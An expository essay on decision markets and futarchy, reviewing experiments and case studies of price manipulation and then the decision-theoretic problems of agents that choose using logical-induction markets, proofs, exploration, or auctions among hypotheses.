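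Most of these arguments assume that traders will find and use any profitable lie. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested whether people do this. The traders had no outside stake in the decision, so the experiment was about lies like the energy expert's lie about wind.

The experimenters recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each trader saw two urns of 100 balls and knew how many in each were black, either 32 or 68. The trader could then bet in two markets, one for each urn, on whether a ball drawn from it would be black. Depending on the group, a computerised decision maker whose goal was to get a black ball drew from both urns, picked one by coin flip, picked one by a lottery that favoured the higher price, or always picked the urn with the higher price. If it drew from only one urn, it cancelled the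 bets on the other.

The experimenters made manipulation as easy as they could. They excluded nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules, and they showed traders the expected payout in each market. On average, manipulation returned about five times as much as honesty. Each trader played eight rounds. The first experiment gave the following results.

| How the decision maker chose | Traders | Worse urn had the higher price | Decision maker chose the worse urn |
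|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both | 67 | 17.4% | n/a |
| Coin flip | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Lottery favouring the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

When traders could profit by lying, prices that influenced the decision were less accurate. The errors in the two markets added up to about 6 percentage points more than when the decision maker drew from both urns. When traders couldn't profit by lying, there was no clear difference. So some traders did manipulate prices, but much less than the theory predicts. Most of the wrong prices can't have come from manipulation, since the worse urn had the higher price about 17% of the time even when traders had no decision to influence.

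In the second experiment, Teschner and colleagues paired traders, with 92 people under the coin-flip rule and 94 under the rule that always picked the higher price. A trader who pushed down the better urn's price now risked having her partner push it back up. The two groups' prices were about equally accurate, and the experimenters concluded that a second trader eliminates manipulation.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. In the rounds where people could gain by lying, the estimated difference between the groups was −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5 points. An effect as large as the one in the first experiment would also fit those numbers. The second experiment does show that manipulation didn't become much worse when people traded in pairs.

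Teschner and colleagues also conclude that choosing by lottery does more harm than good. Their lottery was so close to a coin flip that it nearly doubled the rate of bad choices. If the decision maker had picked the less favoured urn only 10% of the time, the same prices would have led to the worse urn about 27% of the time, still more than 21.8%. But they don't describe scaling the payments by the odds of the draw, which is the part of Chen and colleagues' mechanism that makes honesty profitable. The experiment is therefore evidence against drawing at random without this scaling.

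Teschner and colleagues report that on the American Civics Exchange, which awarded cash prizes based on prices at a monthly deadline, traders manipulated prices just before the first month's deadline. The exchange then switched to a random, unannounced closing time. Its markets weren't conditional, but the last trader in a decision market has the same opportunity to manipulate the final price.

### Pushing prices on Manifold

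Experiments on traders with an outside stake have given mixed results. Teschner and colleagues cite some in which manipulators failed to make prices less accurate, and others in which they misled the people watching the market.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested working markets on a much larger scale. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 markets on Manifold, the site that hosted the coin experiment. They randomly assigned each market to have its price raised by 5 percentage points, lowered by 5, or left alone. This opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the raised and lowered groups, and they tracked how quickly it closed.

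| Time after the bets | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that were more expensive to move, so none of these bets can have cost more than $2 at the exchange rate of the time.

They explain the result with a model in which traders learn from prices. When the price rises, traders who think it is too high bet against it, but others take the rise as a sign that somebody knows something. The more weight traders give to the price, the longer the manipulation lasts.

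The differences between markets fit this explanation. After a week, prices had moved 33% of the way back in markets with an above-median number of traders, and 17% in the others. They had moved 47% of the way back when the question was also on the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave traders a second estimate, and 23% when it wasn't. The experimenters couldn't assign these features at random, so other differences between the markets may be partly responsible. Some of the comparisons were also only weakly significant.

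Manifold's traders bet with a currency they could convert into charitable donations but not into cash. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore ran a smaller follow-up in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72, and found broadly similar results. However, they could follow the full set of markets for only six days before Manifold suspended most of them.

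These results count against the common belief that other traders quickly undo any manipulation. They are weaker evidence against Hanson's argument, because he already accepts that an unexpected trade can move the price. Manifold's traders had no particular reason to expect a manipulator, so they had no incentive to prepare for one.

These prices also weren't used to make decisions. If prices in a decision market behaved the same way, a 5-point push to one option's price would shrink to about 3 points after two months. The remaining push could change the decision only if the options were otherwise within about 3 points of each other, and then the wrong choice would usually do little harm. A manipulator who bet again just before the decision would have a larger effect.

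People may also react badly to the possibility of manipulation. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers underused the information in prices when there were manipulators in the market. Suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating. A rule that lets prices determine the decision removes this source of error, but it leaves nobody to catch actual manipulation.

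### Very large traders in a simulation

The pushes on Manifold were small, but some newer exchanges allow individual bets of millions of dollars. In 2024 a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump temporarily raised Trump's odds on the exchange Polymarket. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) used a computer simulation to study how long the effect of such a trader, known as a "whale", might last.

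The simulated bettors trade on an election with two possible results. At every step, each bettor receives a noisy signal of true public opinion and combines it with her previous estimate to form a new one. She then places the order that suits her budget and her attitude to risk. The price rises if the bettors want to buy more than they want to sell, and falls if they want to sell more.

Smart and colleagues add a rich bettor with a mistaken estimate to a market. The market usually corrects the price quickly. The size of the distortion depends on the bettor's share of all the money in the market multiplied by the error in the estimate. The distortion lasts longer if the other bettors copy the market price or are slow to change their minds.

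How fast bettors learn can make a large difference. A typical bettor in the simulation gives 30% weight to her old estimate at each step, so less than 1% of an old mistake remains after five steps. If she gave it 90% weight, 59% would remain.

The simulation supports Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation of why some manipulations last, but it can't show how common they are. Its bettors keep receiving new information about the truth, which makes the price easier to correct than it would be for a question such as the effect of a new tax. The simulation also has no decision and no cancelled bets, so it doesn't test whether a whale could get a bad policy adopted.

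### Markets that make decisions

Organisations that issue their own cryptocurrency have gone furthest in using market prices to make decisions. Since 2023, MetaDAO has used conditional markets to accept or reject proposals about its governance and spending. For each proposal, people trade MetaDAO's token in two markets, one conditional on the proposal passing and the other on it failing. MetaDAO adopts the proposal if the token's average price over the trading period is sufficiently higher in the first market. This resembles Hanson's idea of choosing a chief executive by the company's share price.

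This version of futarchy, sometimes called asset futarchy, doesn't require anyone to define or measure welfare, because the token's price serves as the goal. It also gives people a reason to manipulate the market. Suppose an organisation has $1 million and a million tokens, each worth $1. An insider proposes that it pay her $100,000 for nothing. If the proposal passes, each token will be worth 90 cents, so honest traders should reject it.

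She can try to get it passed by paying $1.01 for tokens in the market where trades stand only if the proposal passes. She loses 11 cents on each, so she comes out ahead unless people sell her more than about 909,000 tokens, or 91% of the total. Everyone who understands the proposal should be glad to sell at that price. But if most holders aren't paying attention, she may have to buy only a few thousand. So the organisation's safety depends on how many tokens informed traders can sell before trading closes, which is again the problem of a fixed supply of shares.

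MetaDAO's experience shows that an organisation can make real decisions this way, but it is much harder to tell whether the decisions are good. If the token rises after a proposal passes, nobody can observe what it would have been worth if the proposal had failed, and the rise may reflect the wider market, since most cryptocurrency prices rise and fall together. To measure the quality of its decisions, MetaDAO would need a comparison, such as a set of close proposals that it accepted or rejected at random.

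In 2025, Optimism, which runs a network built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried a design that allows a better comparison. It used play-money markets to choose projects for grants according to how much they would increase the money deposited on its network, while its usual grants council made its own selection. Optimism could then compare the two groups on that measure.

Even so, a trial of this kind is weak evidence of which method is better. Each side chose only a handful of projects, so one unusually successful or unsuccessful project can determine the result. The dollar value of the deposits also changes with the prices of the deposited cryptocurrencies. And a market that ranks projects by their expected growth may favour those that would have grown without a grant. To find out how much growth the grants caused, Optimism would have to choose more promising projects, fund some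 at random, and compare them with the rest.

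## A market inside an agent: prices on actions that are never taken

An artificial agent could run a decision market internally by simulating small programs as the traders. The market would price each of the agent's possible actions, and the agent would take the action with the best price. Theorists study agents like this because a program that reasons about its own choices has to be uncertain about them in some way, and a market of simulated traders can supply the probabilities.

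### Prices for mathematical claims

A program's source code and inputs determine what it will do, just as the definition of π determines its 87,653rd digit. Ordinary probability theory requires certainty about such facts. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, and a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

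*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) models a reasoner's uncertainty about mathematics by treating its probabilities as market prices. The algorithm repeats the following steps every day.

1. A theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements.
2. Each simulated trader submits a rule for how many shares of each claim it will buy or sell at any given prices. A share pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false.
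3. The algorithm searches for prices at which all the orders together can make almost no profit, however the claims turn out. The limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, so the traders as a group can never gain more than $1.

Suitable prices exist because the traders' rules must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't make an order jump. Without this requirement, a trader could buy the claim "this claim's price today is below 50 cents" below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, making a profit at every price. A continuous rule that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm can therefore price claims about its own prices, which an agent needs if its choices depend on those prices.

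The market eventually includes every trader whose program runs in polynomial time. The algorithm gives the first trader on its list half of the total budget, the second a quarter, and so on. The order of the list is arbitrary, and the same trader may appear more than once.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader who bought one share a day would risk a limited sum until the proof appeared, and would gain 50 cents a day after that. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that no fast trader can exploit.

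Many useful properties follow from this requirement. The price of each claim converges, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. If someone can quickly write down a series of provable claims, the prices of those claims approach $1 long before the theorem prover reaches them. If nobody can find a pattern in some distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If prices kept violating any of these properties, some trader could profit from it forever.

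The requirement resembles a classic argument for the laws of probability: anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that this standard is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker can beat her just by knowing one logical fact that she doesn't. A logical inductor only has to withstand fast bookmakers, and only in the long run, so it would still qualify if someone set all of its prices to zero on the 23rd day.

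The requirement also doesn't constrain prices where traders can't win or lose money. This becomes a problem when the agent uses the prices to choose actions.

### An agent that takes the smaller bill

Suppose an agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill every day. Its utility U is the amount it takes divided by ten, so it gets 0.5 from the $5 and 1 from the $10. It follows this rule:

take the $5 if E[U | it takes the $5] > E[U | it takes the $10]; otherwise take the $10

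Both expectations come from that day's prices in a logical inductor. The agent calculates a conditional probability by dividing one price by another, as in Hanson's version without refunds. Suppose "it takes the $10" trades at 20 cents, and "it takes the $10 and gets a utility of 1" trades at 10 cents. The probability of getting a utility of 1, given that it takes the $10, is then 10/20, or 50%.

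A trader can turn these shares into a conditional contract. It buys one share of the second claim for 10 cents and sells half a share of the first for 10 cents, so it pays nothing up front. If the agent takes the $10, the trader gains 50 cents if the utility is 1 and loses 50 cents if it isn't. If the agent takes the $5, both shares are worthless and the trader breaks even.

The agent therefore has a conditional market for each action and follows the max rule, which makes it a decision market. Its rule is also the formula for evidential decision theory (EDT).

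Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, showed that this agent may end up taking the $5 for ever. In his construction, one trader starts with nearly all the money. (If the algorithm listed the same trader in the first nine places, it would start with 99.8%.) Every day, this trader bets enough to hold the two forecasts at these levels:

| | Forecast utility | True utility | Rich trader's bets |
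|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent takes the $5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stand and break even |
| If the agent takes the $10 | About 0 | 1 | Cancelled |

The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5. The rich trader loses no money, because its forecast for the $5 was right and the agent never takes the $10, for which its forecast was false. The trader has the same amount of money the next day and can do the same again.

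Other traders may know that the $10 is worth more, but they can't afford to move the price. Their bets on the $10 are also void, so they never profit from being right. The prices still meet the requirement for a logical inductor, because no trader can make money from the error.

The construction assumes that the theorem prover works out each day's choice and payoff before the next day's trading. If it takes longer, the rich trader can bet only on days far enough apart for each bet to settle before the next, and the agent will take the $5 on those days.

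This worst-case construction shows that some logical inductors mislead the agent, but not that most would. Researchers often use worst cases here because it is hard to work out how money in a logical inductor will move between traders. Still, the guarantee has a gap. If a trader of this kind started out rich, further trading might never correct the prices.

### How a rich bettor can block a policy

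A person could do the same thing in a futarchy. A wealthy bettor who dislikes a policy bets heavily that it will turn out badly. The government rejects the policy, the market refunds her, and she can use the same money against the next proposal.

Suppose wind has a 90% chance of making a profit and solar has a 50% chance. The bettor wants to stop the energy company from building wind, so she offers to sell wind contracts at 49 cents. She would lose an average of 41 cents on each if the company built wind. But as long as she can meet every order at that price, the company builds solar and she loses only the interest on her deposit.

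She needs about as much money as everyone who wants to bet against her. A seller at 49 cents puts down 51 cents to cover a possible $1 payout, and a buyer puts down 49 cents. If she sold at 10 cents to make wind look hopeless, she would need nine times as much money as the buyers.

The expert who disparaged wind in the energy example wanted to profit from what she knew about solar. This bettor makes no profit in the market, so she must have some other reason to want the policy blocked. In a logical inductor, no trader needs a motive, because the traders include every fast program and some of those programs will place these bets. They never lose money on them because the bets are refunded.

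### The same mistake in agents that use proofs

Agents that reason by proof can make a similar mistake without any market. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that knows its own source code, wants as much money as possible, and must choose between $5 and $10. It spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it with more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

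If the agent searches for long enough, it will find such a proof and take the $5, even though no such proof should exist, since the agent gets whichever bill it takes. The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P.

Let P be the claim that the agent gets $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10.

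1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will eventually find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own logic can follow this reasoning.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

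Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Like the rich trader's price, it makes the $10 look worthless, so the agent never takes the $10 and never discovers its mistake. The market agent makes this mistake only if the wrong traders start with the money, whereas this proof-based agent always does so if it searches for long enough.

Changing how the agent searches for proofs can help in simple cases. Suppose it looks for any proof of what each action would earn, starting with the shortest, and acts on the first one it finds. It will take the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the problem in an equivalent, more complicated form, the correct proof gets longer while a spurious one may not, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

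An agent that calculates probabilities instead faces a further difficulty. Once it is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any outcome given that it does is 0 ÷ 0. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) says that such an agent would need to know which laws of logic fail when it assumes something contradictory, and expresses doubt that this question has a meaningful answer. Mathematicians seem able to answer some questions like this. Garrabrant and colleagues note that before anyone had proved Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could say sensible things about what would follow if it were false, but consider it unclear how well logical inductors can do the same.

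A little uncertainty about which action the agent will take avoids dividing by zero, but the forecast for an unlikely action may still be unreasonable. In an example that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent nearly always takes the left-hand path. It believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that many other things would then go wrong too. It therefore expects terrible results from going right, even if the right-hand path is better. Similarly, the market price of "it takes the $10" can be slightly above zero while the forecast for the $10 is completely wrong.

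### Making the agent try everything

If the trouble is that the agent never takes the $10, one remedy is to make it do so occasionally. Garrabrant's version needs no dice. The agent picks a small number ε, say 1%, and checks the prices before choosing:

1. If the price of "it takes the $5" is below 1 cent, it takes the $5.
2. If the price of "it takes the $10" is below 1 cent, it takes the $10.
3. Otherwise it compares the two forecasts as before.

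The agent thus takes any action that traders are nearly sure it won't take. Suppose it has been taking the $5 every day, so the price of a share in "it takes the $10" drops below 1 cent. The agent then takes the $10, and anyone who bought that share receives $1. Traders learn to buy whenever the price gets that low, which keeps it at around 1 cent. The agent still takes the $10 on about 1% of days, but the traders can't predict which ones.

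On those days, the bets on the $10 stand. The rich trader has been selling contracts for almost nothing that now pay $1 each, so it loses money to the traders who knew better. After enough such days, it can no longer hold the price down, and the agent begins to choose the $10 deliberately. Garrabrant's result is that the agent comes to take the $10 on all but about 1% of days. (Strictly, the share of days on which it takes the $5 keeps returning to about 1% or less, though it could rise in between.)

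Like the lottery that Chen and colleagues proposed, exploration gives every action some chance of being taken, but it doesn't scale up the payments for unlikely actions. Scaling is unnecessary because the agent faces the same choice endlessly. Even a small profit on 1% of days would add up to an unlimited gain, which a logical inductor's prices prevent.

The method also shares the lottery's main drawback. An agent that makes 100,000 decisions will deliberately go against its own judgement about 1,000 times, and any of those decisions could be disastrous if the stakes are high.

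The rich trader can lose money on its false bets only if the agent sometimes takes the $10. Keeping the market's probability for every action above zero isn't enough. One suggestion was to add traders who would bet on every action, so that the market's probability for each stayed above ε even if the agent never took it. But if the agent never took the $10, the rich trader's false bets would still be void, and it would lose nothing.

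### When exploration teaches the wrong lesson

Exploration can also mislead an agent when other parts of its world respond to predictions of what it will do. Garrabrant showed this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's own prices are the predictor. Let A be the amount the agent takes, and P(A=5) the probability that its market gives to taking the $5. Its utility is now

U = (A + 100 × P(A=5)) ÷ 1000

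The agent still gets a little more for taking the $10, but it gets far more if the market predicts that it will take the $5. Ignoring the small effect of exploration, the possible results are:

| | Market predicts the $5 | Market predicts the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the $5 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Agent takes the $10 | 0.110 | 0.010 |

The market adjusts to the agent's habits, so its predictions are usually right in the long run. An agent that settled on the $5 would get 0.105 a day, and one that settled on the $10 would get 0.010. The exploring agent settles on the $10.

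Suppose the agent starts out taking the $5 but occasionally explores by taking the $10. Traders don't know when it will explore, so on those days P(A=5) is as high as usual and the agent gets 0.110 instead of 0.105. Traders who bet that the $10 does better make money, and the agent soon starts taking the $10 regularly. Traders then come to expect the $10, so P(A=5) drops and the agent's utility falls to 0.010.

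Exploration doesn't reverse the change. When the agent now tries the $5, it gets only 0.005, because the market still predicted that it would take the $10. In every trial, before and after the change, the $10 yields 0.005 more than the $5, so the trials never show the 0.095 that the agent lost by changing its habit.

So the agent uses EDT's formula but behaves like a follower of CDT. An explored action gives no evidence of what the predictor expected, because the predictor couldn't foresee it. If it could, trying the $5 would yield 0.105 and the agent would learn to take it. Dynomight's design for settling only random decisions gives different answers to Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

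People who favour CDT may see no mistake here, because on any given day the prediction is already fixed and the $10 is worth 0.005 more. But exploration was meant to show the agent what would happen if it took each action, and it gives no information about what would happen if the agent took the $5 regularly.

The same thing can happen between two agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose an exploring agent plays against an equally powerful agent that tries to predict its move and copy it. They start by cooperating. When the first agent tries defecting, the second fails to predict it and cooperates, so the first does better than it did by cooperating. The first agent learns to defect, the second learns to predict this, and both end up defecting.

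Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants someone who would never steal. A theft that happened only through exploration might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't predict it or might dismiss it as a one-off. The agent would then have evidence that stealing is profitable, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole routinely.

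Letting the agent know when it was about to explore would not help. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it could then treat those days as a separate case and fail to apply what it learned to ordinary days. Exploration has to be unpredictable for the agent to learn from it, but that unpredictability also makes an explored action a poor guide to a deliberate one.

### Relying on what the agent can prove

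The chicken rule is a less wasteful counterpart to exploration for agents that reason by proof. If the agent ever proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes this willingness to defy a proof as a way to avoid spurious proofs.

The rule works without the agent having to act on it. If the agent found a proof that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10, making the proof's conclusion false. As long as the agent's logic is sound, no such proof exists, so the agent can't show that the $10 is worthless merely by showing that it won't take it. Unlike exploration, the rule doesn't require the agent to take bad actions.

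A related fix is to make the market's prices consistent with what the theorem prover has already proved. In the original problem, it is easy to prove that if the agent takes the $10, its utility is 1. The market would have to give this statement a probability of 1, so the claim "it takes the $10 and its utility is not 1" would be priced at zero. As long as there is any chance that the agent takes the $10, its expected utility given that it does is then exactly 1. The rich trader can't change that forecast, however much it bets, so the agent takes the $10.

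This solves Garrabrant's original example, but only because the value of each action is easy to prove. An agent choosing between two medical treatments can't deduce their results from its source code, so it has to generalise from experience, and the prices for a treatment it never tries are again open to manipulation. The repair also wouldn't change the answer in the Newcomb-like case, since the formula there implies the $10 is worth 0.005 more whatever the market predicts.

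### Changing how the traders are scored

Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes running the market once for each possible action. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) The algorithm gives every trader the assumption that the agent takes the $5, collects their orders and sets one group of prices, then does the same for the $10. The agent uses each group of prices to estimate the utility of the corresponding action. This method never divides by the probability of an action, so an action with probability zero causes no arithmetic error.

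The algorithm then rewards traders only for the bets they made when the supposed action was the one the agent actually took. The hope is that traders who predict well for real actions will also predict well for hypothetical ones. But a trader can predict accurately when the supposed action is taking the $5 and make up its forecasts when it is taking the $10. If the agent always takes the $5, the algorithm never scores the made-up forecasts. Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a natural starting point but says that it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

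Hudson has suggested adapting joint scoring rules, which reward equally informed forecasters for beating one another. The algorithm would split each trader into two with the same knowledge and make one's gains equal the other's losses. A logical inductor already limits what its traders can win as a group, but its traders know different things, so the richest trader with a particular piece of knowledge might still profit by steering the agent towards a predictable action. Competing against an equally informed trader would cancel that profit, as it does for Hudson's forecasters.

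This removes one motive for misleading the agent, but the rich trader in the 5-and-10 problem doesn't have that motive, because its false price earns no profit and only avoids a loss. Hudson's theorem also assumes that forecasters will tell the truth if they can profit at a rival's expense by doing so. The traders in a logical inductor are fixed programs, so two copies of the rich trader would both price the $10 at zero, and neither would correct the other. The designer would have to build traders that respond to the incentive, consider only their present payment, and can't learn to cooperate with their copies.

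Even then, an action that the agent never takes would have no definite price. Its price would be left over from a time when traders were less sure what the agent would do. That price might well be reasonable, since traders once risked money on it, but the payments don't guarantee this.

Another way to correct these prices is to settle the bets on actions that are never taken. In a futarchy, human judges could rule on what a rejected policy would have done. Or anyone who claimed that a policy would be disastrous might have to supply a short computer model that fits the known data and predicts the disaster. Opponents could answer with a model that fits the data equally well and predicts no harm, and the market would pay out according to the models. The wealthy bettor could then lose money on a policy that nobody adopted. However, traders would be forecasting the judges' verdicts or the models'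 results, so the method used to settle the bets would limit how good the agent's choices could be.

A more radical change is to have traders put money behind actions instead of forecasts, so that those who backed the chosen action lose money if it goes badly.

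## Auctioning the right to decide

An agent can avoid pricing the actions it doesn't take by auctioning each decision to the highest bidder. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) build such an agent in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Programs bid for the right to choose the agent's action, and the winner pays its bid and collects the resulting reward. The winner is much like an adviser with a share of the profit, except that it receives the whole reward and pays for it.

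### One round of the auction

The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it sees a list of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues call the competing programs hypotheses, because each is in effect a theory of how the agent should act. Each hypothesis has an account, and a round goes as follows.

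1. Every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it.
2. It bids the promised amount, or everything in its account if it has less than that.
3. The highest bidder wins. The agent takes the option that the winner recommended, and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward.
4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. The losers pay nothing.
5. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

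A hypothesis that wins with a bid of 0.7 gains 0.2 if the reward is 0.9 and loses 0.3 if it is 0.4. If it keeps bidding more than the reward, its account runs out and it can no longer win.

The allowance gives hypotheses with little money a chance to be tested. The total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the sum each hypothesis receives over all rounds grows without limit. For example, the hypothesis in place i on the list could receive 1 ÷ (n × i²) in round n.

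### The $5 and $10 bills at auction

In a logical inductor, a rich trader could make the agent take a $5 bill for ever by pricing the $10 bill at nothing. Suppose the agent instead auctions the choice among three hypotheses:

- Five recommends the $5 and promises $5. It starts with $1,000.
- Boast also recommends the $5, but promises $12. It starts with $20.
- Ten recommends the $10 and promises $10. It starts with $2.50.

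To keep the arithmetic simple, each receives an allowance of $1 a round, and Ten wins any tie. (Dividing every amount by 20 would bring the rewards and promises into the range from 0 to 1.)

| Round | Five bids | Boast bids | Ten bids | Agent takes | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $12 | $2.50 | $5 | −$7 |
| 2 | $5 | $12 | $3.50 | $5 | −$7 |
| 3 | $5 | $8 | $4.50 | $5 | −$3 |
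| 4 | $5 | $6 | $5.50 | $5 | −$1 |
| 5 | $5 | $6 | $6.50 | $10 | +$3.50 |
| 6 | $5 | $7 | $10 | $10 | $0 |

Boast wins the first four rounds but loses money each time. Ten saves its allowance until it can outbid the others in round 5. It then earns enough to afford its full bid from round 6 on.

Five starts with 400 times as much money as Ten, but it can't stop the agent from taking the $10 by claiming that the $10 is worthless. That claim would have no effect in the auction, because a hypothesis that recommended the $10 and promised nothing would bid nothing. To stop the agent, Five would have to bid more than $10 for a decision that earns it $5. It gets no refund, so without its allowance it would run out of money within 200 rounds.

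### Two conditions

The auction is only one way to build such an agent. Oesterheld and colleagues propose a definition of rationality that consists of two conditions on the agent's choices and estimates, neither of which involves an auction.

One condition rules out lasting overestimation. If e(t) is the agent's estimate in round t and r(t) is the reward it receives, then

(1/T) × Σ [e(t) − r(t)], summed over rounds 1 to T, must have an upper limit of at most 0 as T grows.

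In other words, for any positive margin, there must be a round after which the average estimate never exceeds the average reward by more than that margin. The agent may underestimate by any amount.

The other condition, called coverage, concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects. Let h(t) be a hypothesis's promise in round t. The hypothesis outpromises the agent if h(t) > e(t). If this happens infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against the hypothesis from a set M of test rounds, in which it took the option that the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record on those tests is

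Σ [r(t) − h(t)], summed over the rounds in M up to T.

If we look only at the rounds T in which the hypothesis outpromises the agent, this record must fall towards minus infinity. So the agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis's higher promises only if the total by which the hypothesis has fallen short of its promises grows without bound.

Neither condition achieves much alone. An agent that always took the $5 and expected nothing would never overestimate, and one that always expected the highest possible reward would never meet a better promise. Together, they make the agent take the $10:

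1. Ten keeps its promise exactly whenever the agent follows it, so its record is always zero.
2. The agent therefore has no grounds for rejecting Ten for ever. From some round on, its estimate must be at least $10.
3. Because its estimates can't stay too high on average, its average reward must approach $10.
4. It can only achieve this by taking the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

An agent that meets both conditions is a boundedly rational inductive agent. Its rationality is bounded because it considers only a given class of hypotheses, such as programs that run within some time limit.

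The promises make the tests informative. Suppose the agent instead followed whichever policy had earned more when tested. In even rounds it can choose 0.2 or 0.4, and in odd rounds 0.6 or 0.9. If it tests "take the larger number" only in even rounds and "take the smaller number" only in odd rounds, the first policy averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. But a hypothesis can recommend the larger number and promise 0.4 in even rounds and 0.9 in odd ones. The rewards match those promises whichever rounds the agent uses for testing, so it can't keep rejecting the hypothesis forever.

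### Why such an agent exists

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the auction produces an agent that meets both conditions, as long as a program can list all the hypotheses and compute each one. The agent can add hypotheses to the auction a few at a time, so it doesn't need to run infinitely many at once.

The proof that the agent doesn't overestimate relies on the hypotheses' accounts. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so no account that has been positive can fall below zero. The winners' total overpayment therefore can't exceed their allowances. With the sample allowance above, the agent's average overestimate is at most about 0.012 over the first 1,000 rounds and 0.00002 over the first million.

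To prove coverage, suppose a hypothesis keeps outpromising the agent. In each of those rounds, its account must hold less than its promise, since otherwise it would have bid the full promise and the agent's estimate would have been at least as high. But its allowance adds up to an unlimited amount, so it must have lost that money in the rounds it won, which are the rounds that test it.

The agent has to be slightly slower than the hypotheses it considers. If they all run within some time limit, the auction exceeds that limit by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes, but not by nothing at all. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could simulate it, always recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. That hypothesis would outpromise the agent without ever facing a test. (This assumes that the agent keeps facing real choices in which it expects less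 than the maximum.)

### Gambles and unpredictable digits

If a fast program can always identify an option that pays at least some known amount when the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least the average of those amounts. The same holds for a random option with a known mean, provided that its payoffs are independent. A hypothesis that promises slightly less than the mean will earn a good record, because the average payoff approaches the mean over many tests. The agent must then either expect at least that much or eventually accept the hypothesis's offer.

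The result also applies to payoffs that are mathematically determined but too hard for the agent to predict. Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known amount x or a payoff equal to the binary digit of π at position 2^t. The auction agent can't calculate these digits, but it learns to take the digit when x is below 0.5 and to take x when x is above 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that no program with the agent's computing power can pick out in advance a set of rounds in which the digits average anything other than 0.5. Otherwise, the agent might test the digits in rounds where they average less than 0.5.

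These guarantees concern the option the agent takes, so they don't depend on what the alternatives would have paid. This matters when an option's value depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose one option pays a certain 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5 and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both values and took the higher one would reach a contradiction, because the second option is worth more than 0.5 only if the agent doesn't take it. The auction agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

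### Two such agents in a game

Oesterheld and colleagues also let two of these agents play the same game repeatedly. Each cares only about its reward in the current round, so the threat of later punishment gives neither a reason to cooperate.

In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player who defects is therefore sure of at least 0.2. The theorem covers any pattern of joint play that gives each player more than the most they can guarantee themselves with a fixed action, which is 0.2 here. For every such pattern, there are two agents that meet both conditions and whose long-run play comes arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, no agent that meets both conditions averages less than that guaranteed amount in the long run.

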